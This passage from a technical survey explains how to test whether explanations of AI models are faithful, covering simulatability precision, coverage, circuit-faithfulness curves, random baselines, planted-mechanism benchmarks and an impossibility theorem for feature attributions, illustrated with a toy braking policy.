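In an example from Chen and colleagues, GPT-4 explained that a bacon sandwich is hard to find in Casablanca because people in Morocco don't commonly eat pork. A reader would expect the same answer for pork belly, but GPT-4 answered that pork belly is not hard to find there. Precision, the share of such expectations that match the model's answers, was about 80% on yes-or-no questions and did not correlate with how plausible people found the explanations. To check this measure, Chen and colleagues made a model defend the answer it had not chosen, and precision fell from 83.4% to 38.2%.

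The Crafter benchmark by Kim and colleagues applies the idea to policies, and its faithfulness score is a form of precision. Their own explainer checks its draft in four steps:

1. List the separate claims in the draft.
2. Identify the claims that rest on attributions or on the language model's general knowledge instead of direct queries to the policy.
3. For each of these claims, plan up to three queries whose results could contradict it.
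4. Run the queries, remove or rewrite the claims that fail, and omit or qualify those that remain uncertain.

For example, a draft explanation may be that the agent made a stone pickaxe because it wanted iron. The explainer can test this by removing the iron from the state. If the agent still makes the pickaxe, that is evidence against the explanation.

| Source of the explanation | Faithfulness | Informativeness | Fluency |
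|---|---|---|---|
| Raw output of several explanation tools | 0.20 | 0.29 | 0.26 |
| Language model without tools | 0.14 | 0.85 | 0.99 |
| Language model with tools, claims untested | 0.17 | 0.90 | 0.99 |
| The same, with claims tested | 0.46 | 0.90 | 0.97 |

A language model scored the last two columns. The model without tools wrote almost perfectly fluent text, but only 14% of the predictions drawn from that text were correct. Giving the model tools hardly helped until it also had to test its claims.

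Kim and colleagues compared two ways of revising the same draft explanations: testing their claims, or only having the language model reflect on them. Testing gave the better explanation in 34 of 41 scenarios. They did not try the same number of extra queries without aiming them at particular claims, so some of the gain could come from seeing more of the policy's behaviour. Testing also increased the amount of text processed about 2.6-fold. Even with testing, more than half of the predictions were wrong.

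### Knowing the task without knowing the model

Someone who has never seen the braking policy would guess that the car brakes when an obstacle is near and the speed is high. This guess predicts the policy's behaviour in every normal state. But it is based on general knowledge of driving, so it can't be used to predict what this policy does when the two sensors disagree.

Standard datasets in table form have the same weakness. Kim and colleagues tested explanations of models that predict diabetes, reoffending and credit risk. The evaluator had to predict whether a change to a person's data would raise or lower the model's output, so guessing would score 0.5. The language model without tools scored 0.74, higher than the explainer that tested its claims (0.70). It had no access to the models, but its general knowledge included the link between high glucose and diabetes, which a well-trained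 model will usually have learned too.

To separate the two kinds of knowledge, Kim and colleagues removed the most important feature from each dataset and retrained the models. The language model still treated glucose as important, although the new diabetes model was trained without it. Its average score fell to 0.60 in their table, or 0.68 in their text, while the explainer that tested its claims scored 0.71. The drop came mainly from the reoffending data, and the language model's score on the diabetes data rose. The three Crafter policies avoid much of this problem because their goals are unusual.

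Hase and Potts control for prior knowledge in another way. A second observer sees the model's answer but not its reasoning, and the difference between the two observers' scores shows what the reasoning adds. For their more varied questions, they also choose cases where the observer and the model disagree about the right answer, so the observer can't succeed by giving its own answer.

A model can also answer questions about driving correctly without using that information to drive. *CausalDriveBench* (Chembu, Rao and colleagues, 2026) asked driving models which objects in a scene affect the car and what would happen if the scene changed. The accuracy of their answers did not correlate with that of their planned trajectories. The comparison included only ten driving models, so it could have missed a moderate relationship, but trajectories still need to be tested directly even when a model's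 answers are good.

### Explanations with few, easy claims

When the test questions come from the explanation itself, a cautious explanation gets easier questions. The braking policy shows the effect if each explanation is tested on every state for which it gives a prediction:

| Explanation | States with a prediction | Correct | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| "It never brakes at low speed" | 4 of 8 | 4 | 100% |
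| "It brakes only if sensor 1 flags an obstacle and the speed is high" | 8 of 8 | 7 | 88% |
| "It brakes only if either sensor flags an obstacle and the speed is high" | 8 of 8 | 8 | 100% |

The first explanation has perfect precision but doesn't help predict when the car will brake. It scores as high on precision as the correct rule and higher than the second explanation, which is right in nearly twice as many states. Removing claims that fail a test can cause the same problem, because it raises precision even if little of the explanation remains.

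The difference shows up in *coverage*, the share of a fixed set of states for which an explanation gives a prediction. Generality is a slightly different measure. If similarity is the share of inputs on which two states agree, the first explanation has a generality of 0.44 and the other two have 0.57. The gap is small because the four low-speed states differ in their sensor readings, although the car doesn't brake in any of them.

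*Counterfactual Simulatability of LLM Explanations for Generation Tasks* (2025) extends precision to free-text answers by counting a prediction as correct if the model's output is among those the reader expected. Predictions from an explanation that allowed almost any output would then almost always count as correct, so the method includes only inputs for which the explanation considerably narrows the possible outputs.

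Kim and colleagues report informativeness alongside faithfulness for this reason. Testing the claims did not lower informativeness, which suggests that their explainer didn't succeed just by cutting content. But the language model that scores informativeness rates how useful an explanation seems for making predictions. It is instructed to ignore whether the explanation is true, and it doesn't count the states the explanation covers. Kim and colleagues suggest adding a set of test states that is the same for every explanation. For a policy, that set should include rare but important decisions, since an explanation could cover 96% of the recorded driving states in the earlier example without predicting that the car brakes.

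## Comparing explanations on both measures and testing the measures

Claiming less in a written explanation can raise its precision. Including more features in a list can lower its sufficiency loss, and a list of the whole input always has a loss of 0. A mask that keeps every pixel easily satisfies the faithfulness terms of VisionMask's training loss, so Zuo and colleagues added a penalty on the mask's area to rule it out. A faithfulness score therefore means little without the explanation's size, and it also matters how well random explanations of that size score.

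### Faithfulness at every size

The braking policy has so few features that a tester can check every possible set. In state (1, 1, 1), with 0 as the replacement value, the results are:

| Features kept | Lowest sufficiency loss | Average over all sets of this size | Sets with the lowest loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1 of 1 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.67 | 2 of 3 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.17 | 2 of 3 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 1 of 1 |

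The lowest loss reaches 0 at two features, so a third adds nothing. But a perfect score with two features is weak evidence that an explainer works, because picking two at random gives a perfect score two times out of three.

When explanations are plotted by size and faithfulness, one is clearly better than another if it is both smaller and more faithful. The R-Mask of Lu and colleagues was clearly better than the version without penalties in Gopher, but not in Ms. Pac-Man, where its smaller mask preserved fewer decisions. Because each method has only one point on the plot, we also can't tell how R-Mask would have done with a larger mask.

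Mueller, Geiger and colleagues therefore measure a whole curve in *MIB* (2025), a benchmark for methods that find circuits in language models. They define the faithfulness of a circuit C as

f = (m(C) − m(nothing)) / (m(whole model) − m(nothing))

where m is the preference for the correct answer over an alternative. A value of 0 means that the circuit recovers none of this preference, and 1 means that it matches the model. They compute f at ten sizes, from 0.1% to 100% of the model's connections, and summarise the curve in two ways. One score is the area under the curve. The other is the area between the curve and the line f = 1, where lower is better. A circuit that outperforms the model improves the first score and worsens the second.

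A single area can hide curves that cross. With the braking score in place of m, the three rankings from the deletion and insertion tests give these results:

| Ranking | f with one feature | f with two | f with three | Area under the curve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensor 1, speed, sensor 2 | 0.67 | 1 | 1 | 0.72 |
| Speed, sensor 1, sensor 2 | 0.33 | 1 | 1 | 0.61 |
| Sensor 1, sensor 2, speed | 0.67 | 0.67 | 1 | 0.61 |

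The last two rankings have the same area, but the sensor ranking is better for a reader who wants one feature and the speed ranking is better for a reader who wants two.

The areas in *MIB* also give little weight to small circuits. Circuits with up to 1% of the connections account for only 1% of the area, although those are the ones a person might be able to study. A method that recovered nothing until it had more than half of the connections would still get 0.75 on the second score, about the same as random circuits (0.68 to 0.75). It is safer to report the curve itself, or the score at the circuit size readers will see.

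*Self-Supervised Discovering of Interpretable Features for Reinforcement Learning* compares explainers by the return of new policies trained to see only the pixels each explainer selects. This comparison, too, is fair only if the masks are equally large, since a larger mask shows the new policy more of the image. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) makes a better-controlled comparison between circuits checked on sampled inputs and circuits whose behaviour a program has proved over a whole range of inputs. The proved circuits were robust in every case, and the sampled ones much less often. The circuits were of comparable size, so the gain did not come from including more of the network.

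### Random explanations of the same size

Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, turn the comparison with chance into a statistical test. They draw random circuits and count how many are less faithful than the proposed one. If all 29 of 29 are less faithful, the proposed circuit is more faithful than 90% of random circuits at the 5% significance level, because 0.9²⁹ ≈ 0.047. No pair of features could pass this test for the braking policy, because even the best pair is more faithful than only one of the three possible pairs.

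The result depends on how good the random explanations are. *Efficient Automated Circuit Discovery in Transformers using Contextual Decomposition* (2024) reports that a circuit with 0.4% of a language model's nodes was more faithful than 80% of random circuits, even when these contained up to about 60% of the model. However, the random circuits in *MIB* seem to recover almost nothing even with half of the connections, so beating large random circuits may be easy. For images, random masks should also resemble the explainer's masks in shape, because removing one connected region usually does more damage than removing scattered pixels. One option is to use the explainer's map from an unrelated state.

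Ignoring size can reverse a comparison. In *Explanation Multiplicity*, Mahale (2026) used 15,840 combinations of settings from published software to search for the circuit that GPT-2 uses to continue sentences with the right name. A fixed rule then turned each of the 7,561 usable circuits into a short statement about where in the network the behaviour is located and how widely it is spread. The table shows how often two combinations led to different statements.

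| Pairs compared | Circuits from the search | Random circuits |
|---|---|---|
| All sizes together | 73.2% | 67.7% |
| Equal sizes only | 27.5% | 42.3% |

When circuits of equal size are compared, the search is clearly more stable than chance. When all sizes are pooled, it looks less stable than chance, because a random circuit with 1,000 or more connections touches every component of the network and so always leads to the same statement, which makes random circuits look stable. Mixing sizes can distort a comparison of faithfulness in the same way, although these figures measure only stability.

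The experiment also shows why testers should fix their settings before they see any scores. The most common statement was that the behaviour was in the early layers (41.1% of circuits), followed by the late layers (28.5%). Requiring everyone to use the same evaluation metric reduced the disagreement only from 73.2% to 59.4%. An analyst who could choose the settings after seeing the scores could support either account. XRL-Bench allowed a milder form of this choice by keeping the better of two rankings for each score.

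Mahale registered the analysis plan and the rules for excluding circuits in advance. The rules still removed 52% of the combinations, ranging from 0.3% of those scored by comprehensiveness to 78% of those scored by sufficiency, so the exclusions need reporting too. As another safeguard, Mueller and colleagues keep a private test set that developers can't tune on. Someone testing explanations of a policy could choose the replacement value, the recorded output and the sizes on some episodes, then score the explainers on others.

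### Episodes and trained policies

A thousand states from a few episodes contain much less information than a thousand independent states. If the scores in neighbouring states have a correlation of ρ, and the correlation fades at a constant rate with distance, then n states are worth about

n · (1 − ρ)/(1 + ρ)

independent ones. With ρ = 0.9, a thousand states are worth about 53, and the true standard error is 4.4 times the one that a formula for independent states would give.

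A *bootstrap* over episodes avoids estimating ρ. The tester draws whole episodes at random with replacement, recomputes the average difference between two explainers, and repeats this thousands of times. The middle 95% of the results form the interval. Mahale similarly resamples combinations of settings instead of pairs, because two pairs that share a combination aren't independent.

More episodes still can't show whether an explainer works on other policies. Suppose its average score varies between trained policies with a standard deviation of 0.1, and between independent states of the same policy with one of 0.3. With P policies and n states from each, the standard error is

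√(0.1²/P + 0.3²/(P·n))

Sampling a thousand states from one policy gives a standard error of 0.10, almost all of it from the choice of policy. Sampling a hundred states from each of ten policies instead reduces it to 0.03.

Explanations can vary considerably between networks trained for the same task. In *Signal or noise?*, a study of networks that classify heart recordings, attribution maps had an average correlation of 0.52 between networks that differed only in their random starting point. The maps could still be accurate, because the networks may rely on different parts of the recording. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves that no ranking of strongly correlated features can be faithful, stable and complete at once. For example, one training run might produce a car that reads only sensor 1, and another a car that reads only sensor 2. To be faithful to both cars, a ranking must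 either change between them, which makes it unstable, or leave the sensors tied, which makes it incomplete.

Instability is a more serious warning when only the data or the random seed changes, not the network. *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (2025) suggests calling a circuit stable only if versions found on at least 100 resampled datasets have an average overlap above 0.8. Overlap is the number of connections two circuits share, divided by the number that appear in at least one of them. *Certified Circuits* (2026) reports an average overlap of 0.973 between runs with different seeds. High overlap alone doesn't show that a circuit is faithful, because a method that returned the same circuit for every network would have an overlap of 1.

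### Networks with a known mechanism

Even a careful comparison relies on the correct explanation getting the better score. Testing whether it does requires a network whose mechanism the tester already knows.

Putting a known pattern into the training data doesn't ensure that the network uses the whole pattern. In *AttributionLab*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2023) trained a network on images with informative objects in the centre and at the edge. It reached 100% accuracy on the training data but used only the objects at the edge. An explainer that correctly left out the centre would have received a lower score in a test that assumed the network used both.

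They therefore set a network's weights by hand. The network counts the pixels of certain colours and reports the most common colour, so every pixel of those colours matters equally and the background is irrelevant. An attribution passes if its F1 score, which combines correctly marked and missed pixels, is at least 0.5. Integrated Gradients, which adds up gradients along a path from a reference image to the real one, failed with a black reference image but passed with the true background colour, a dark grey. Occlusion Sensitivity also needed the true background. DeepSHAP, a fast approximation of Shapley values, found the relevant pixels but often misidentified whether they supported or opposed the answer.

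Because the correct attributions are known, Zhang and colleagues could also test the faithfulness scores. They ranked the explainers by each score and compared each ranking with the true one. They repeated the test after adding units that make the network react unpredictably to unfamiliar colours, as a trained network might. The table gives the rank correlations with the true ranking.

| Network | Insertion | Deletion | Sensitivity-N |
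|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores unfamiliar colours | 0.42 | 0.61 | 0.81 |
| Reacts unpredictably to them | 0.02 | 0.47 | 0.65 |

Sensitivity-N removes sets of features and checks whether the output drops in proportion to their total attribution. With the unpredictable network, the insertion score was no better than guessing. Picard and colleagues had found insertion rankings more stable than deletion rankings on photographs, so a stable score can still be inaccurate. The correlations are rough because they come from ranking only a few explainers.

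For circuits, researchers can use Tracr, a program that compiles a written algorithm into a transformer, the type of network behind language models. Shi and colleagues applied three strict tests to two compiled circuits and four that researchers had found in trained models:

- *Equivalence*: the circuit and the full model are equally likely to outperform each other on a random input.
- *Independence*: once the circuit is removed, the performance of what remains is unrelated to that of the full model.
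- *Minimality*: every connection matters more than connections added to the circuit at random.

Both compiled circuits passed all three tests, so a correct circuit can pass them, at least if it is very clean. Of the other four circuits, one passed two tests, one passed only minimality, and two passed none.

In *InterpBench* (2024), Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues instead trained networks to follow a chosen mechanism. Suppose they wanted a braking network with a unit for "obstacle". They would run the network on (1, 1, 1), replace that unit's activity with the value it takes on (0, 0, 1), and train the network to give the score for an open road, −0.5. They would also replace the activity of units outside the mechanism and train the network to keep its score unchanged. Without this second kind of training, outside units still influenced the output.

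The collection has 86 such networks. On the 16 used for the main comparison, ACDC, which tests connections by intervening on them, was significantly better at finding the planted circuits than a method that learns a mask over the network's nodes (p ≈ 0.0004). Earlier comparisons used circuits that people had worked out by hand, and showed no clear difference between the two methods.

*MIB* includes one network of this kind, and its results show that a method can do well on faithfulness but badly on correctness. Measuring the effect of each connection exactly, one at a time, gave the best faithfulness curve for the names task on GPT-2, with an area of only 0.02 between the curve and a perfect score. On the network with the known circuit, the same method had an AUROC of 0.28 for picking out the true connections, against 0.44 for random scores and 0.81 for the best method. Mueller and colleagues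 suggest that the method had too few examples because it is slow, and that removing connections singly may not predict the effect of removing several together. The two results come from different networks, and the figures from the known circuit are imprecise, since random scores should average 0.5 rather than 0.44.

### Whether planted mechanisms are too simple

A method could do well on these networks and still fail on a trained policy. Compiled transformers have mostly zero weights and don't spread several quantities over the same neurons. The networks in *InterpBench* are more realistic, with weights distributed much like those of ordinary trained networks, but each performs only one small task. Gupta and colleagues reply that their benchmark is a worst-case analysis, since a method that can't find the circuit in these networks won't give faithful results on the largest language models.

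This reply works better for failures than for successes, and even failures need checking. Some gradient-based methods did worse than ACDC in *InterpBench*, perhaps because training the networks to follow their mechanism perfectly had left them with very small gradients. An ordinary policy might not have this problem. The small gradients did not seem to harm another method, which uses Integrated Gradients and did about as well as ACDC. The planted circuits may also be less exact than intended. When Gupta and colleagues set activity to zero instead of replacing it with activity from another input, units outside the circuits also affected the output.

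Simplicity can matter a great deal. In the experiment by Zhang and colleagues, adding a single realistic complication reduced insertion's correlation with the truth from moderate to almost none. Planted policies should therefore include the complications that cause trouble in real ones, such as duplicate inputs and odd reactions to abnormal states. The three braking networks that take the maximum of the sensors, their minimum, or sensor 1 alone would make a small test of this kind. Removing one feature at a time would pass this test, but Shapley values that fill in a missing sensor from normal driving data would fail.

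### Bilodeau and colleagues' theorem

Known-answer tests show how methods do on particular networks. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, prove a limit that holds for a whole class of methods. They consider someone who uses an attribution to choose between two descriptions of how a model responds when one feature changes a little, such as "the output rises" and "the output falls". The theorem has four conditions:

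- The attributions are *complete*, meaning that they add up to the difference between the model's output and its average output on a set of reference inputs, called the baseline.
- They are *linear*. If the model is a sum of separate functions, one for each feature, then each feature gets the attribution it would get from its own function alone.
- The feature varies continuously, and the baseline includes values outside the range that the question is about.
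- The possible models include ones that fit either description within that range and consist of a few straight pieces elsewhere. Neural networks of moderate size meet this condition.

Shapley values and Integrated Gradients are both complete and linear. For any rule that uses only the attribution, the theorem states that

specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

Here specificity is the chance of answering correctly when the first description is true, and sensitivity is the chance of answering correctly when the second is true. Each is calculated for the model for which it is lowest. Tossing a coin gives 0.5 for both, so no rule is guaranteed to do better than guessing.

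The proof works because attributions also depend on what the model does far from the current input. Suppose a car's braking score depends only on its speed, the car is travelling at 60 km/h, and the baseline is a stationary car. Model A's score rises steadily from 0 at a standstill to 1 at 60 km/h and keeps rising. Model B's score rises from 0 at a standstill to 1.5 at 40 km/h, then falls to 1 at 60 km/h and keeps falling. By completeness, speed has an attribution of 1 − 0 = 1 in both models, although going slightly faster raises the score in A and lowers it in B. Conversely, a third model that matched A above 50 km/h but started from 0.5 at a standstill would give speed an attribution of only 0.5, despite responding to small changes at 60 km/h exactly as A does.

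People do draw such conclusions from attributions. Bilodeau and colleagues cite a study of clinical trials in which researchers concluded from near-zero Shapley values that a rule for admitting patients had no effect on the measured benefit.

They also looked at averages, since a worst case may not be typical. For a simple family of curves with randomly chosen shapes, the sign of the attribution gave the wrong direction at least a quarter of the time. They then trained ten networks on each of eight datasets and changed one feature at a time by up to 10% of its range. In almost every test, Shapley values and Integrated Gradients were close to guessing, both on which direction the output would change and on whether it was sensitive to the feature. Gradients and LIME sometimes did much better on tabular data, but no method did well on images.

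Shapley values are meant to divide up the difference from a baseline, not to predict the effect of small changes. A defender could therefore object to scoring them on small changes, which fits the argument by Shanklin and colleagues that a score has to match what the explanation claims. But then Shapley values can't support the advice people often take from them, such as which feature to change.

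### Ways round the theorem

The theorem doesn't cover the gradient, which describes very small changes correctly by definition. It also doesn't apply if the user knows that the model is simple, for example linear.

Another option is to attribute the output to groups of features. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proves that ordinary attributions can fail even for very simple functions with a single group of correlated features, and that grouped attributions can avoid this. If the braking policy's two sensors count as one feature, "obstacle", then in state (1, 1, 1) the obstacle gets 1 and high speed gets 0.5. These numbers correctly predict how much the score drops when either feature or both are removed, but they don't show whether the car needs both sensors.

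Bilodeau and colleagues recommend defining the question narrowly and querying the model directly. To find out whether a feature matters, the user tries n random values of it within a distance δ and looks for a change in the output of at least ε. If the output can't change faster than a known rate L, this test never raises a false alarm, and it finds a real effect with a probability of at least

1 − (1 − 2ε/(Lδ))ⁿ

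With L = 1, a feature change of 5% and an output change of 1%, five queries give 1 − 0.6⁵ ≈ 0.92. The number of queries needed grows exponentially with the number of features that change together, and is about 20,000 for ten features.

A computer can quickly run that many queries on a policy network for a single decision. Questions about return take far longer to answer, because each query is a whole episode. A walking robot that acts every 0.02 seconds would have to walk for more than four days without a break to complete 20,000 episodes of 1,000 steps. The guarantee also may not hold for return, since a slightly different step can determine whether the robot crosses a bridge or falls off it.
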